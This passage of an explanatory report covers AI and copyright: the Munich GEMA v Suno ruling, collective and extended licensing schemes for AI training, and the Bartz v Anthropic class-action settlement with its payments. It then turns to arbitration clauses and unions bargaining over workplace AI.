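The court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. Suno had argued that its model's weights contain only general musical patterns. The judges compared the songs with the outputs by ear and concluded from the similarities that versions 3.5 and 4 of the model had memorised all six works. The weights contain probabilities rather than recordings, but the court considered this a form of copying, much like an MP3 file, which also discards some of the original sound. It held Suno, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs because the users' simple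 prompts did not determine the music.

The court ordered Suno to stop:

1. copying the six works in the United States to train a model;
2. storing them in a model;
3. offering that model in Germany;
4. distributing arrangements of them through the model's outputs.

The court can fine Suno up to €250,000 for each breach or impose up to six months' detention. Under German law, these fines go to the state, not to GEMA. GEMA also won a declaration that Suno owes damages, but only for three of the songs and the "Mambo No. 5" chorus. The court did not set an amount. Suno must disclose its revenue from infringing those works since July 2023.

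The bans probably give GEMA more leverage than the damages do. A developer can reliably remove a song only by retraining the model, so a ruling on six songs could force it to withdraw or rebuild a product. Suno may face less of this pressure because the court examined only versions 3.5 and 4, and the company had released version 5 in September 2025. GEMA might have to prove that newer versions also memorised the songs.

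GEMA could challenge the American training in Munich only because it is a collecting society. Section 131 of Germany's Collecting Societies Act lets a society bring all its claims against the same infringer in one court, even if other courts would normally hear some of them. The judges decided that this includes claims about conduct abroad. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) points out that music publishers and record labels cannot use the rule. A songwriter who acts through GEMA can therefore bring claims in a German court that she could not bring there on her own.

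Because the training took place in the United States, the judges applied American copyright law to it and rejected Suno's fair use defence. They distinguished the case from *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, in which the authors had not shown that the models produced close copies of their books. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) adds that the judges treated Suno's evasion of YouTube's protection as evidence of bad faith. American courts don't have to follow this reasoning, and they have not yet decided similar claims against Suno by Universal and Sony.

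The argument about market harm is less convincing. The judges reasoned that because Suno's service had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, it would significantly affect the market even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close match. But GEMA's testers got that rate by entering the original lyrics, and most visitors presumably did not. The court had some better evidence in YouTube tutorials on how to make cover versions of well-known songs with Suno. The judges also rejected one of GEMA's claims because a user might need 176 attempts to get a song, which meant that Suno had not made the songs available at a time of the user's choosing.

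### What European law leaves a society to license

The same chamber of the Munich court decided both cases, so the Suno ruling is weak evidence that other judges would agree. The High Court in London reached a different conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion in November 2025, finding that it does not store copies of its training images. A month later, the appeals court in Hamburg held that the EU exceptions for text and data mining can cover the creation of a training dataset. It also took a strict view of when an opt-out counts as machine-readable, which makes it harder for copyright owners to opt out.

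The Court of Justice of the European Union has yet to rule on the issue. In its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher is challenging the use of its articles by Google's Gemini chatbot. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, delivered a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. He believes that the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train on copyrighted works without paying (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). However, he considers the question hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He also describes some of his views on such hypothetical matters as provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

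Szpunar takes a stricter view of chatbots that retrieve articles to answer questions. They may infringe publishers' rights if they bypass a barrier such as a paywall, or if an answer reproduces an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Developers can still report the facts in an article.

If the court agrees with him, European societies will find it harder to sell licences for training itself. They can still sell them for works whose owners have opted out or that a developer obtained unlawfully. They may also be able to charge for models that memorise works, since the Munich judges held that the exception covers analysing works but not keeping copies in a model. They can also license retrieval, which is easier to count.

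How much publishers can charge for retrieval depends on what they would lose by refusing it. Szpunar thinks they are in a strong position because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disagrees because, as the opinion itself notes, Google uses the same crawlers for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. In Nash's terms, the publisher has a poor outside option, while Google can use another publisher's article. This objection is much weaker for developers without a dominant search engine. A society that represented most of a country's publishers would also make it harder for Google to find replacement articles.

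### Licences that owners choose to join

Several societies offer voluntary licences for AI:

| Body | Works | What customers can do | Terms and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Licensing Agency (UK) | Books, journals and magazines | Train generative AI models | Announced in April 2025; authors receive their share through the society ALCS, and publishers through its counterpart PLS |
| Copyright Clearance Center (US) | Mainly journals, books and news | Use works in a company's internal AI systems, with a separate licence for training AI systems that outsiders use | Added internal AI uses to its existing annual licences in July 2024 |
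| Copyright Agency (Australia) | Published text and images | Use works in AI tools at work | Part of its licensing for businesses |
| GEMA (Germany) | About 178,000 sound files in a dataset called PLAI | Train music generators | Launched in July 2026 with one customer |
| Stim (Sweden) | Songs by members who take part | Train music generators | Launched in September 2025; the start-up Songfox was the first customer, and fees combine an initial payment with a share of revenue |
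| RSL Collective (US) | Web pages | Crawl pages, train on them or use them in answers | Free and non-exclusive for owners; launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit and Yahoo, but no commitment from a major AI developer |

The American and Australian societies extended their existing licences for copying at work to cover AI. Their typical customer is a pharmaceutical company or bank whose staff want to summarise articles with an AI tool, not a developer that trains a general-purpose model. Such companies are easier to sign up because they already pay for copying, and an annual fee costs them much less than a lawsuit. But signing up thousands of them gives a society little leverage over OpenAI or Google.

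PLAI, GEMA's dataset for developers, includes the rights to the recordings as well as the compositions, so customers don't have to negotiate separately with record labels. But it is small compared with the millions of recordings in Suno's training data, and may not be enough for a developer that wants to imitate every popular style.

Stim has tried to solve the distribution problem by requiring customers to use software from the company Sureel that estimates how much each song influenced an output. If these estimates are reliable, Stim can pay songwriters for individual outputs rather than relying only on proxies. But the estimates are hard to check. A new song may resemble an old one because the model learned from it, or because both follow the conventions of the same genre.

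Voluntary licences have spread slowly. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) cites a 2025 EU Council questionnaire, which found that collecting societies still rarely licensed works for AI training. Authors have to know that a scheme exists and then join it. Independent creators often have less time for this than other authors, although they have the most to lose. The catalogue is therefore incomplete, and a developer that buys a licence can still be sued by anyone who has not joined.

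Developers can also license the works they most want directly from rightsholders. Wolters Kluwer cites a British Film Institute study that counted more than 79 direct AI licences worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. Suno settled Warner Music's lawsuit in November 2025 and took a licence from the company. Each such agreement improves the developer's alternative to a deal with a collecting society.

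A collective licence may help copyright owners in court even if few developers buy it. In 1994 a US appeals court rejected the oil company Texaco's claim that fair use covered its photocopying of journal articles, partly because Texaco could have bought a licence through the Copyright Clearance Center. Owners hope that AI licences will have the same effect, since lost licence fees would count as harm to their market. However, the judges in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* refused to count lost fees for AI training. Szpunar's opinion suggests that licences may not be enough to win in Europe either. Schrepel reports that Szpunar acknowledged that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce its revenue, but Szpunar still concluded that the exception applies.

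Wolters Kluwer would rely more on technology than on new legislation. It proposes standard licence terms that computers can read and automatic records of use, much as online advertising systems handle billions of small transactions a day. The RSL Collective is attempting something similar. Website owners put their terms in a file that crawlers can read, and can ask for payment each time a crawler collects a page or a chatbot uses it in an answer. This would make licensing much cheaper, but a crawler's operator can still ignore the file. The records show which pages a developer collected, but not how much each one contributed to a trained model.

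### Licences that cover people who never joined

An extended collective licence by law also covers non-members who own the same type of work and have not opted out, which solves the problem of a collecting society's incomplete catalogue. Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states introduce such licences when asking each owner individually would be too burdensome. The society must already represent enough owners in the field, treat members and non-members equally, and publicise the licence before it takes effect.

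Denmark approved the first extended collective licence for AI on 8 December 2025. The collecting society Tekst & Node can now license literary works for use in AI tools in primary schools and for internal use in companies and institutions (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). The approval does not cover training a chatbot for the public.

Danish copyright owners decide separately whether to opt out of the text and data mining exception and whether to opt out of the extended licence. If they do nothing, the exception lets anyone with lawful access mine their works for free. If they opt out of only the exception, Tekst & Node can license their works and they are entitled to a share of the fees. If they opt out of both, users need their individual permission. Koda, which represents Danish composers, and the Danish publishers' association have advised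 their members to opt out of the exception, and many owners have done so.

An extended licence could give a society the near-complete coverage that gives a pool its bargaining power, without recruiting anyone. But the society gains leverage only if the developer can't use the works for free when negotiations fail. The EU exception lets developers do so unless the owner has opted out, and few websites have. The second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) concludes that member states cannot solve this problem themselves, because a national licence cannot override an exception in EU law.

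Spain tried to go further than Denmark. In November 2024 its government published a draft decree on extended licences for training general-purpose models, but withdrew it two months later because authors' organisations strongly opposed it. The decree would have required developers to stop using a work within ten working days of an opt-out, but it did not specify how they could do this if they had already trained a model on the work.

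That difficulty affects any licence with an opt-out. The simplest solution is to apply an opt-out only to future models and keep paying the owner while the existing one is in use. But an author who objects to AI altogether, or who first hears about the licence after training has finished, gets money for something she wanted to prevent. Giving authors long notice before training would help them more than setting quick deadlines after it.

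A licence that covers only copying for training leaves developers exposed to claims like GEMA's. With such a licence, Suno would still have been liable for the songs in its outputs. Extending the licence to outputs would protect developers better, but would let them sell close substitutes for works whose owners had never agreed to this. A society could limit this by licensing training and requiring filters that block recognisable copies.

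An extended licence under Article 12 applies only in the country that introduces it, which is a serious obstacle for large developers. A developer that wanted the same rights throughout the EU might need 27 licences. This matters much less for the uses that Denmark has approved, since a Danish school can rely on a Danish licence. Extended licences may therefore remain useful for schools and offices even if they never become a practical way to license training.

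Double payment seems easier to solve. If a society's licence costs €3 million and the developer already has a direct deal with a publisher that owns a fifth of the catalogue, the society could take €600,000 off the price. The two sides would still have to agree that the publisher's works account for a fifth of the value, which is the same measurement problem a society faces when it divides a fee among its members.

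### Licences that owners cannot refuse

Some proposals remove the opt-out. In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access, with no right for copyright owners to refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from their AI systems, and a government-appointed committee would set the rate. A single non-profit body would collect the money, and owners who did not belong to a collecting society could register to claim a share.

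India's proposal would give developers complete coverage and protect owners from being undercut by others who license for less. Start-ups would owe nothing until they earned revenue. The government committee would set the price. Owners could lobby the committee or challenge the rate in court, but they could not threaten to withhold their works, so their income would depend largely on how the committee valued those works.

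The European Parliament (2025) commissioned an economic analysis that compared free training, opt-outs, a licensing market and a statutory licence, which lets developers use works without permission in return for payment. Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework* reports that the study favoured the statutory licence because it would best sustain the supply of new creative work that AI depends on.

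The European Parliament itself took a different course. In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 10 March, it called for voluntary collective licences in individual sectors. It also asked the European Commission to give the EU's intellectual property office a role in managing opt-outs and to require developers to be transparent about their training data. If a developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had infringed copyright unless it proved otherwise. This presumption would give societies more leverage, because proving that a particular work was in a secret dataset is often the hardest part of a claim.

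International copyright law may also prevent a statutory licence. The Berne Convention allows exceptions to the right of reproduction only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its author's legitimate interests. A Wolters Kluwer article argues that a licence covering almost every work may not be a special case. A licence limited to training has a better chance of meeting the other conditions, since a single work earns very little from being used in training, but it would not cover infringing outputs. The article concludes that a lawful licence would probably be too narrow to give developers much certainty.

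Governments could instead require payment through a society without taking away the owner's right to refuse. Belgium has done this for online platforms and streaming services. Authors and performers there keep a right to payment even after assigning their copyright to a producer, and only a collecting society can claim the money for them. Subsidiaries of Google, Meta and Spotify have challenged the law, along with several record companies.

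Advocate General Szpunar accepted the principle in an opinion of 19 November 2026, which does not bind the judges. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers that owners must remain free to authorise use without charge, and that the law must prevent double payment and must not block licences covering several countries. A similar right against AI developers would guarantee authors a share of the fee for training on their books even if their contract with the publisher gave them none, but it would not let them decide whether the publisher licenses the books for training.

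## Class actions and the Anthropic books settlement

An American class action can begin with three people and, if a judge agrees, settle the claims of hundreds of thousands of others who had no contact with them. A collecting society, by contrast, needs members or a special statute before it can act for a songwriter. Book authors used a class action to obtain $1.5 billion from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in the largest copyright class settlement in history.

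### How a class action works

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in American federal courts. One or more named plaintiffs file a complaint for themselves and for a class they define, such as everyone who owns the copyright in a book the defendant copied. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that specialised law firms drive most of these cases. These firms pay all the costs in advance and recover them only if they win, which removes the first obstacle in Olson's argument because class members don't have to raise any money.

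The plaintiffs next ask the judge to certify the class. Besides meeting the conditions on size, shared questions, typical claims and fair representation, a class that wants money must normally pass two more tests. The questions its members share must outweigh those that differ between members, and a class action must be a better way to resolve the dispute than the alternatives. Copyright owners often fail the first test because each may have to prove that she owns her work and never licensed it to the defendant. Either side can immediately ask an appeals court to review the judge's decision, but the appeals court may decline.

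After a judge certifies a class, its lawyers must notify the members, individually where they can find them with reasonable effort. A member who wants to sue on her own can opt out by a deadline. Otherwise the result binds her, even if the class loses.

Most certified cases settle before trial. The judge first decides whether the settlement is likely to deserve approval. Members are then notified and can object or leave the class. After a hearing, the judge can approve the settlement only if it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". An administrator then collects claims and pays them. Members who never file a claim usually get nothing but still lose the right to sue.

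### From seven million files to 482,460 works

In August 2024 the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two websites that offer pirated copies. It had also bought and scanned millions of printed books.

Judge William Alsup summarised his June 2025 ruling on fair use in the *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He had found that Anthropic made fair use of the authors' books when it trained language models on them and when it digitised printed books it had bought. But downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use, at least on the evidence at that stage. The authors would still have had to prove the facts to a jury.

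The authors had sued over training and lost on that point, but they still had the piracy claim, which was much easier to turn into a class action. Anthropic had downloaded whole collections in the same way, so the same evidence would cover every book in them. Claims about outputs are harder to combine because someone has to show that the model reproduces each work. GEMA's staff needed 176 attempts to show this for one song.

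Alsup certified the class in July 2025, but only for books with an ISBN or ASIN, the identifying numbers that publishers and Amazon use. Each book's owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

Because early registration counts as evidence that a copyright is valid, the registration rules meant that the class didn't have to prove validity separately for each book. The rules also helped ensure that the works qualified for statutory damages, which American law generally allows only for works that the owner registered in time. After the lawyers applied these conditions and removed duplicates, 482,460 works remained, or about one for every fifteen files.

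Owners of the other books can still sue, but those who registered too late generally have to prove their actual losses, which may be small. Some authors are in this position because their publishers neglected to register their books. Macmillan promised to pay its authors in such cases, according to *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad practices in publishing. The Authors Guild (2026), an American writers' organisation, has asked other publishers to do the same.

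### What certification did to the stakes

Statutory damages depend on how a court judges the defendant's conduct:

| Damages per work | When they apply | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum if the defendant reasonably believed it was acting lawfully | $96 million |
| $750 | Minimum for ordinary infringement | $362 million |
| $30,000 | Maximum for ordinary infringement | $14.5 billion |
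| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Without a class, Anthropic risked at most $150,000 for each book that the three authors owned. Their lawyers spent $2.6 million on experts, document hosting and other expenses, so even at the maximum award they would have needed to win on 18 books to recover it. Certification made the suit financially worthwhile and exposed Anthropic to a loss that could have bankrupted it. Wolters Kluwer thinks this explains why the company settled even though it had won on the training claim.

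In August 2025, about three months before the scheduled trial, the two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or $3,109 per work before deductions. In the earlier model, where a claim settles for the probability of winning multiplied by the damages, this amount is consistent with a 50 percent chance of winning about $6,200 per work or a 2 percent chance of winning the maximum. A company that fears bankruptcy would pay more than the model implies, because a single loss of $72 billion is far worse for it than 48 losses of $1.5 billion spread over many years.

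The authors had reasons to settle too. Anthropic had asked the federal appeals court to review the certification, and a reversal would have left the three authors suing over only their own books. Alsup also saw some risk that disputes over ownership of rights would later break up the class. And if a jury had awarded tens of billions of dollars, the courts might have reduced the award as unconstitutionally large.

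Critics of class actions object that such stakes can force a defendant to settle a weak claim. Judge Posner, who ruled in the tax-loan case, shared this concern when he reversed the certification of a class of people with haemophilia who had caught HIV from blood products (*In re Rhone-Poulenc Rorer*, 1995). The manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 individual trials, but he thought they would feel forced to settle if one jury could decide thousands of claims at once. The objection is weaker in Anthropic's case because a judge had already rejected its main defence to the piracy claim. Still, certification would have created almost the same pressure if that judge had not yet ruled on fair use.

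### Who heard about the settlement, and who left

Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who later took over the case, granted final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes an unusually thorough search for the owners. The administrator, JND, gathered addresses from the Copyright Office, writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers and commercial databases. It wrote to 594,945 potential class members and showed advertisements about 100 million times.

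About 15 percent of those potential members had no working address. JND still reached at least one potential owner of 99.5 percent of the works, because most books have several owners. Wolters Kluwer reports that in autumn 2025 JND had contact details for 97 percent of the publishers but only 66 percent of the authors.

By the February 2026 deadline, 350 members had validly opted out, which removed 1,802 works from the settlement. If one owner of a book opted out, the book was excluded for all its owners. Martínez-Olguín was strict about late requests. She refused one from an entertainment lawyer because JND had posted him three notices and he had asked his publisher about the settlement months earlier. She accepted requests from two co-authors, an aunt and her nephew. The nephew had received no notice, and the aunt lived in Mexico, could not understand the English notice and had had a stroke.

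The court also received 54 objections and comments. Martínez-Olguín rejected all the objections:

| Objection | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Notices reached too few people, discouraged them from leaving or came too late | JND had used every practicable means, and the notice gave the range of damages and explained how to opt out |
| The list should include more books, including unregistered ones | People outside the class cannot object and keep their claims; registration let members share evidence and seek statutory damages |
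| $3,000 per work is too little | It is four times the most common award, and the class could have lost at trial or on appeal |
| Too few people would file claims | Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works |
| Anthropic should license books, credit its sources, delete models or stop training on scanned books | These demands go beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it |
| The case should go to trial | Some members' willingness to take that risk does not make the settlement unfair |
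| The process for resolving disputes leaves out agents and will favour publishers | The court had checked the credentials and possible conflicts of the person who would decide |
| The lawyers asked for too much | The judge had cut their fee |

Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* observes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class. The settlement didn't pay these people, and the court did not have to consider their arguments.

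The small number of opt-outs is weak evidence that authors liked the settlement, though Martínez-Olguín described the class's response as overwhelmingly favourable. A member who files a claim shows only that she prefers about $3,000 to nothing, because to seek more she would have to opt out and find a lawyer willing to sue Anthropic for her alone. Even Graeber, one of the named plaintiffs, said in NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) that he was proud of what the authors had achieved together but hesitated to call it a complete victory.

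### How much each book earned

The final order contains all the deductions needed to calculate the payment per work:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration and other future costs | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three named plaintiffs | −$45,000 |
| Left for copyright owners | $1,377,538,692 |

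If owners had claimed all 482,460 works, the payment would have been $2,855 per work. By 16 April 2026 they had claimed 440,490. Anthropic can't take back the money for the rest, so dividing the fund among the claimed works alone raises the payment to $3,127. The exact figure will depend on interest, the final number of valid claims and how much of the reserve JND spends. If any money is left after a further round of payments, the judge can direct it to a related cause.

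The settlement pays the same amount for every work, whether a bestseller or an academic monograph that sold 200 copies. This avoids the problem of measuring each work's value, which collecting societies cannot avoid. Alsup considered equal payment fair because Anthropic had pirated all the books in the same way. A collecting society would find it harder to justify equal payments for training, since some works probably contribute much more than others.

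Owners of the same book still have to divide its payment. By default, the publisher and the author each get half. If a university press book with three co-authors earns $3,000, the press gets $1,500 and each author gets $500. Owners can claim a different split if their contract supports it. Textbooks have no default because their contracts vary too much.

Large publishers do well under this arrangement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes the British publisher Bloomsbury as saying that the settlement covers 14,087 of its titles. At $1,500 each, its share would be about $21 million. Many authors resented this, although publishers often own or share the rights that Anthropic infringed. Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons*, owned about 400 of the works outright because it had hired people to write them. According to Entangled Text's *Wizards of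 the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026), the company gave the whole payment to the writers.

### Disputes and the first payments

JND began sending proposed splits in late summer 2026, and many were wrong. Writer Beware reported that publishers had made incorrect claims on authors' shares, and the deadline for disputing a split was extended from 30 to 60 days. The Authors Guild told its members in September that some publishers had mistakenly claimed 100 percent of a book and were correcting this. It also asked publishers to give up their claims on books that had long been out of print, since authors can often recover the rights to these.

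Works could remain listed as disputed even when their owners agreed. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, complained that JND still listed seven of her works this way after she and her publisher had both submitted the same split.

If owners can't agree, the lawyer Theodore Cheng decides as special master, a neutral person whom the court appoints for a particular task. He reads the publishing contract in confidence, and nobody can appeal his decision. This makes the process quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit over $3,000, but it means that authors can't learn from earlier decisions how he interprets common contract terms.

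The first payments came later than planned. Hershberger (2026), in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*, reported in September that the class lawyers expected to pay between 1 and 15 November. In October the two sides told the court that they expected to pay in the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports that authors, including the novelist Courtney Milan, began receiving money that week.

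The first instalment was $2,203.56 per work, or $1,101.78 for an author who shares equally with her publisher. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, this payment is about 70 percent of the total, which would make the total roughly $3,150 per work. Owners who still disagree will receive the same amount per work, but later.

Anthropic still owes the fund $450 million plus interest. Under the settlement, this money is due within 30 days of certain events, including a stock market listing. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, so it has until about 19 December to pay.

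### What the settlement leaves open

The release, meaning the claims that members give up, is fairly narrow. Members can no longer sue Anthropic for pirating or copying the listed books before 25 August 2025, including copying them for training. They can still sue over anything Claude produces, whether before or after that date, and over anything else Anthropic does from that date on. A novelist who has accepted her payment can therefore still sue if Claude reproduces her chapters. One objector complained that the release was too narrow, but Martínez-Olguín replied that a narrow release helps the class.

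Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and any copies it made from them, except where it has a legal duty to preserve them as evidence. Wolters Kluwer reports that Anthropic must do this within 30 days after the final judgment and certify it in writing.

The settlement does not require Anthropic to change or delete any model. Anthropic told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released language models on the pirated collections. If that is true, those models contain nothing from the pirated files that retraining could remove. But Judge Alsup had found that Anthropic copied some of the pirated books for training, so it presumably used them only for models it never released.

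The $3,000 per book was payment for piracy, not for training, which Alsup had ruled was fair use. Faisal therefore seems mistaken in describing it as the first price that a court has recognised for training data. Anthropic kept its scans of the printed books it had bought, and the ruling lets it train on them without paying anyone again. A developer that follows this ruling can train on a book for the price of a second-hand copy plus the cost of scanning it. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review either part of the ruling, so neither authors nor developers gained a binding precedent.

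### Why owners claimed so many works

Class members usually don't file claims. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of 149 consumer settlements. In the median case, 9 percent of the people who received a notice filed a claim. The average weighted by case size was 4 percent. Email notices had the lowest claims rate, about 3 percent, compared with about 10 percent for mailed packets that included a claim form.

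In the Anthropic case, owners had claimed only 12 percent of the works by the end of October 2025, but 91.3 percent by the following April. The main reason is probably the size of the payment. Few authors would give up $1,500, whereas a consumer may reasonably decide that $10 isn't worth the trouble of finding an old receipt. Authors also learned about the settlement from their publishers, professional organisations and hundreds of news articles, and JND sent reminders.

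The two rates also measure different things, because the Federal Trade Commission counted people and JND counted works. A work counts as claimed if any one of its owners files. If a publisher claims all 1,000 of its titles but only half of the 1,000 authors file, the rate for works is 100 percent even though only about half of the owners have claimed. Wolters Kluwer searched the works list and found about 20,000 results for Wiley, 19,500 for HarperCollins and 12,000 for Elsevier, so these three companies could have claimed more than a tenth of the list by themselves.

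The proportion of individual authors who filed claims is therefore probably below 91.3 percent, though it would have to be extremely low to match the rate in an ordinary consumer case. Publishers' claims also helped authors, because publishers had to identify each book's authors and JND then wrote to those authors.

Chatbot users are more like the consumers in the Federal Trade Commission's study. Each would have a small claim and no publisher to file it. But a developer has its subscribers' email addresses and payment details, so a settlement could credit their accounts without requiring claim forms. This would work less well for people who use a chatbot without an account.

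### Other lawsuits against AI developers

After the settlement, other owners of book copyrights copied the strategy. Wolters Kluwer found that most of the new book cases involved claims that developers had downloaded from pirate libraries, and that most were proposed class actions. Such claims can still fail. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge excused Meta's downloads as a step in training its models. But he had not certified a class before he ruled, so his decision binds only the thirteen authors who sued.

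Some authors would rather sue individually and try to win more than $3,000. Authors Alliance mentions suits by the publisher of *Chicken Soup for the Soul* and by a group that includes the journalist John Carreyrou. Faisal reports that in November 2026 another group of authors sued six AI developers, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries. The 1,802 works withdrawn from the settlement could in theory cost Anthropic up to $270 million. Owners with the strongest claims or the most money for lawyers gain most from leaving a class that pays everyone equally, so they may be among those who withdrew.

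Judges had refused to certify copyright classes before *Bartz*, most prominently in two cases against YouTube. In 2013 Judge Louis Stanton rejected a worldwide class of copyright owners led by England's Premier League, and Judge James Donato rejected another in 2023. Both thought that issues such as ownership and whether YouTube had a licence would vary too much from one class member to the next. The *Bartz* class avoided much of this difficulty because books have identifying numbers and registrations, and pirate libraries don't hold licences.

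Photographers and website owners would find it harder to gain these advantages. Few of them register each picture or page, and websites often publish material that belongs to other people. They could limit the class to registered works, but this might exclude nearly everyone they hoped to represent.

Privacy classes face a similar problem with consent. In *Brown v. Google*, users complained that Google had collected data while they browsed in Chrome's "Incognito" mode. In 2022 a judge certified a class to seek a change in Google's conduct, but refused to certify one for damages because some users might have known about the practice and accepted it. Google agreed in 2024 to destroy billions of records, but paid the class no damages. In *Rodriguez v. Google*, another judge did certify a class for damages, covering about 98 million people whose app activity Google had collected after they switched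 off a tracking setting. A jury awarded them $425.7 million in September 2025, or about $4.34 each before costs.

A developer's ability to pay also limits what a class action can recover. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the web to build a facial recognition system, and people sued under privacy laws, including an Illinois statute that allows damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Clearview could not afford anything close to the possible total. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the class a claim to 23 percent of the company's value, a stake the parties estimated to be worth about $52 million. The victims would therefore benefit financially if Clearview grew. More than twenty state attorneys general had objected to the settlement, partly because it did little to restrict what the company did with people's faces.

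### How arbitration clauses block class actions

Anthropic had no contract with most of the authors whose books it pirated, but developers do have contracts with their users and can write the terms so that users give up class actions. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class waiver requires each user to bring a claim alone. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use for American consumers contained both, although new users could reject arbitration within 30 days.

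In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a couple who had paid $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. California's courts had refused to enforce class action waivers in many consumer contracts, because the waivers would let companies cheat large numbers of people out of small sums. The Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode this rule. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, it enforced a waiver even though proving an individual claim would cost more than the claim was worth. The Court extended this approach to employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), so companies that hire data labellers can also use class action waivers.

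These rulings bring back the problem that class actions are meant to solve, since almost nobody will pursue a $30 complaint alone. Such clauses cannot stop government agencies from suing, and they don't bind people who never accepted the terms, such as authors or people in someone else's photographs.

Lawyers have found a partial way round them. Consumer and employment arbitration rules usually make the company pay most of the fees, so a law firm can recruit thousands of people and file all their claims at once. In 2020 Judge Alsup, who later certified the class against Anthropic, ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. DoorDash's filing fees alone came to more than $9 million. Mass arbitration can therefore give people leverage even when each claim is small. But each claimant has to opt in, and many companies have since rewritten their terms so that arbitrators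 hear such claims in small batches over several years.

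## Unions: workplace AI rules and the people who train the models

Arbitration clauses leave most consumers to pursue small claims alone, but a union can use arbitration to enforce a contract for a whole workplace. The union brings and pays for the case, and the ruling applies to everyone the contract covers.

Unions bargain mainly with employers that use AI, so few of the AI rules they have won apply to AI developers. Microsoft is a partial exception. In 2023 it promised about 300 video game testers at its subsidiary ZeniMax that it would give notice and bargain if AI affected their work, but it did so as their employer, and the promise doesn't cover the AI products it sells to others. Unions have other dealings with developers, such as training programmes that AI companies fund and the actors' union's talks with OpenAI over its video generator Sora.

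### How a union gets its mandate and uses it

An American union represents a bargaining unit, a defined group of jobs. The employees usually vote on whether they want the union, but an employer can also recognise it voluntarily, as the news company Politico did in 2021. Politico's contract with the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024) names the union as the "exclusive" representative of the company's full-time and regular part-time editorial employees in the United States. The unit excludes managers and most temporary staff.

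Under exclusive representation, the contract also binds reporters who voted against the union or never joined. They can negotiate better terms for themselves, since the contract sets only minimums, but they can't leave the unit without leaving the job. In return, American law requires the union to represent them fairly. The Politico contract deals with free riders by requiring everyone in the unit to join within 30 days, where the law allows it. About half of American states prohibit such rules.

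A union's main leverage is the strike. Strikers lose their pay, so a union with a large strike fund can hold out for better terms. Most contracts prohibit strikes while they are in force. Politico, for example, can dismiss employees who strike before their contract expires on 31 January 2027.

Until then the union relies on grievances, which are complaints that the employer has broken the contract. If the two sides can't settle a grievance, a neutral arbitrator hears the evidence and makes a binding decision, which courts rarely overturn.

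American employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but can refuse to bargain over many other business decisions. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* argues that using AI to do union members' work falls under this duty. Even if it does, the employer only has to negotiate in good faith. After a genuine deadlock, it can usually impose its final offer, so the union still needs a credible threat to strike.

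### What Hollywood's strikes won in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the major studios and streaming services. In 2023 the writers went on strike for 148 days (DLA Piper, 2023) and the actors for 118 days. AI was a central issue in both strikes.

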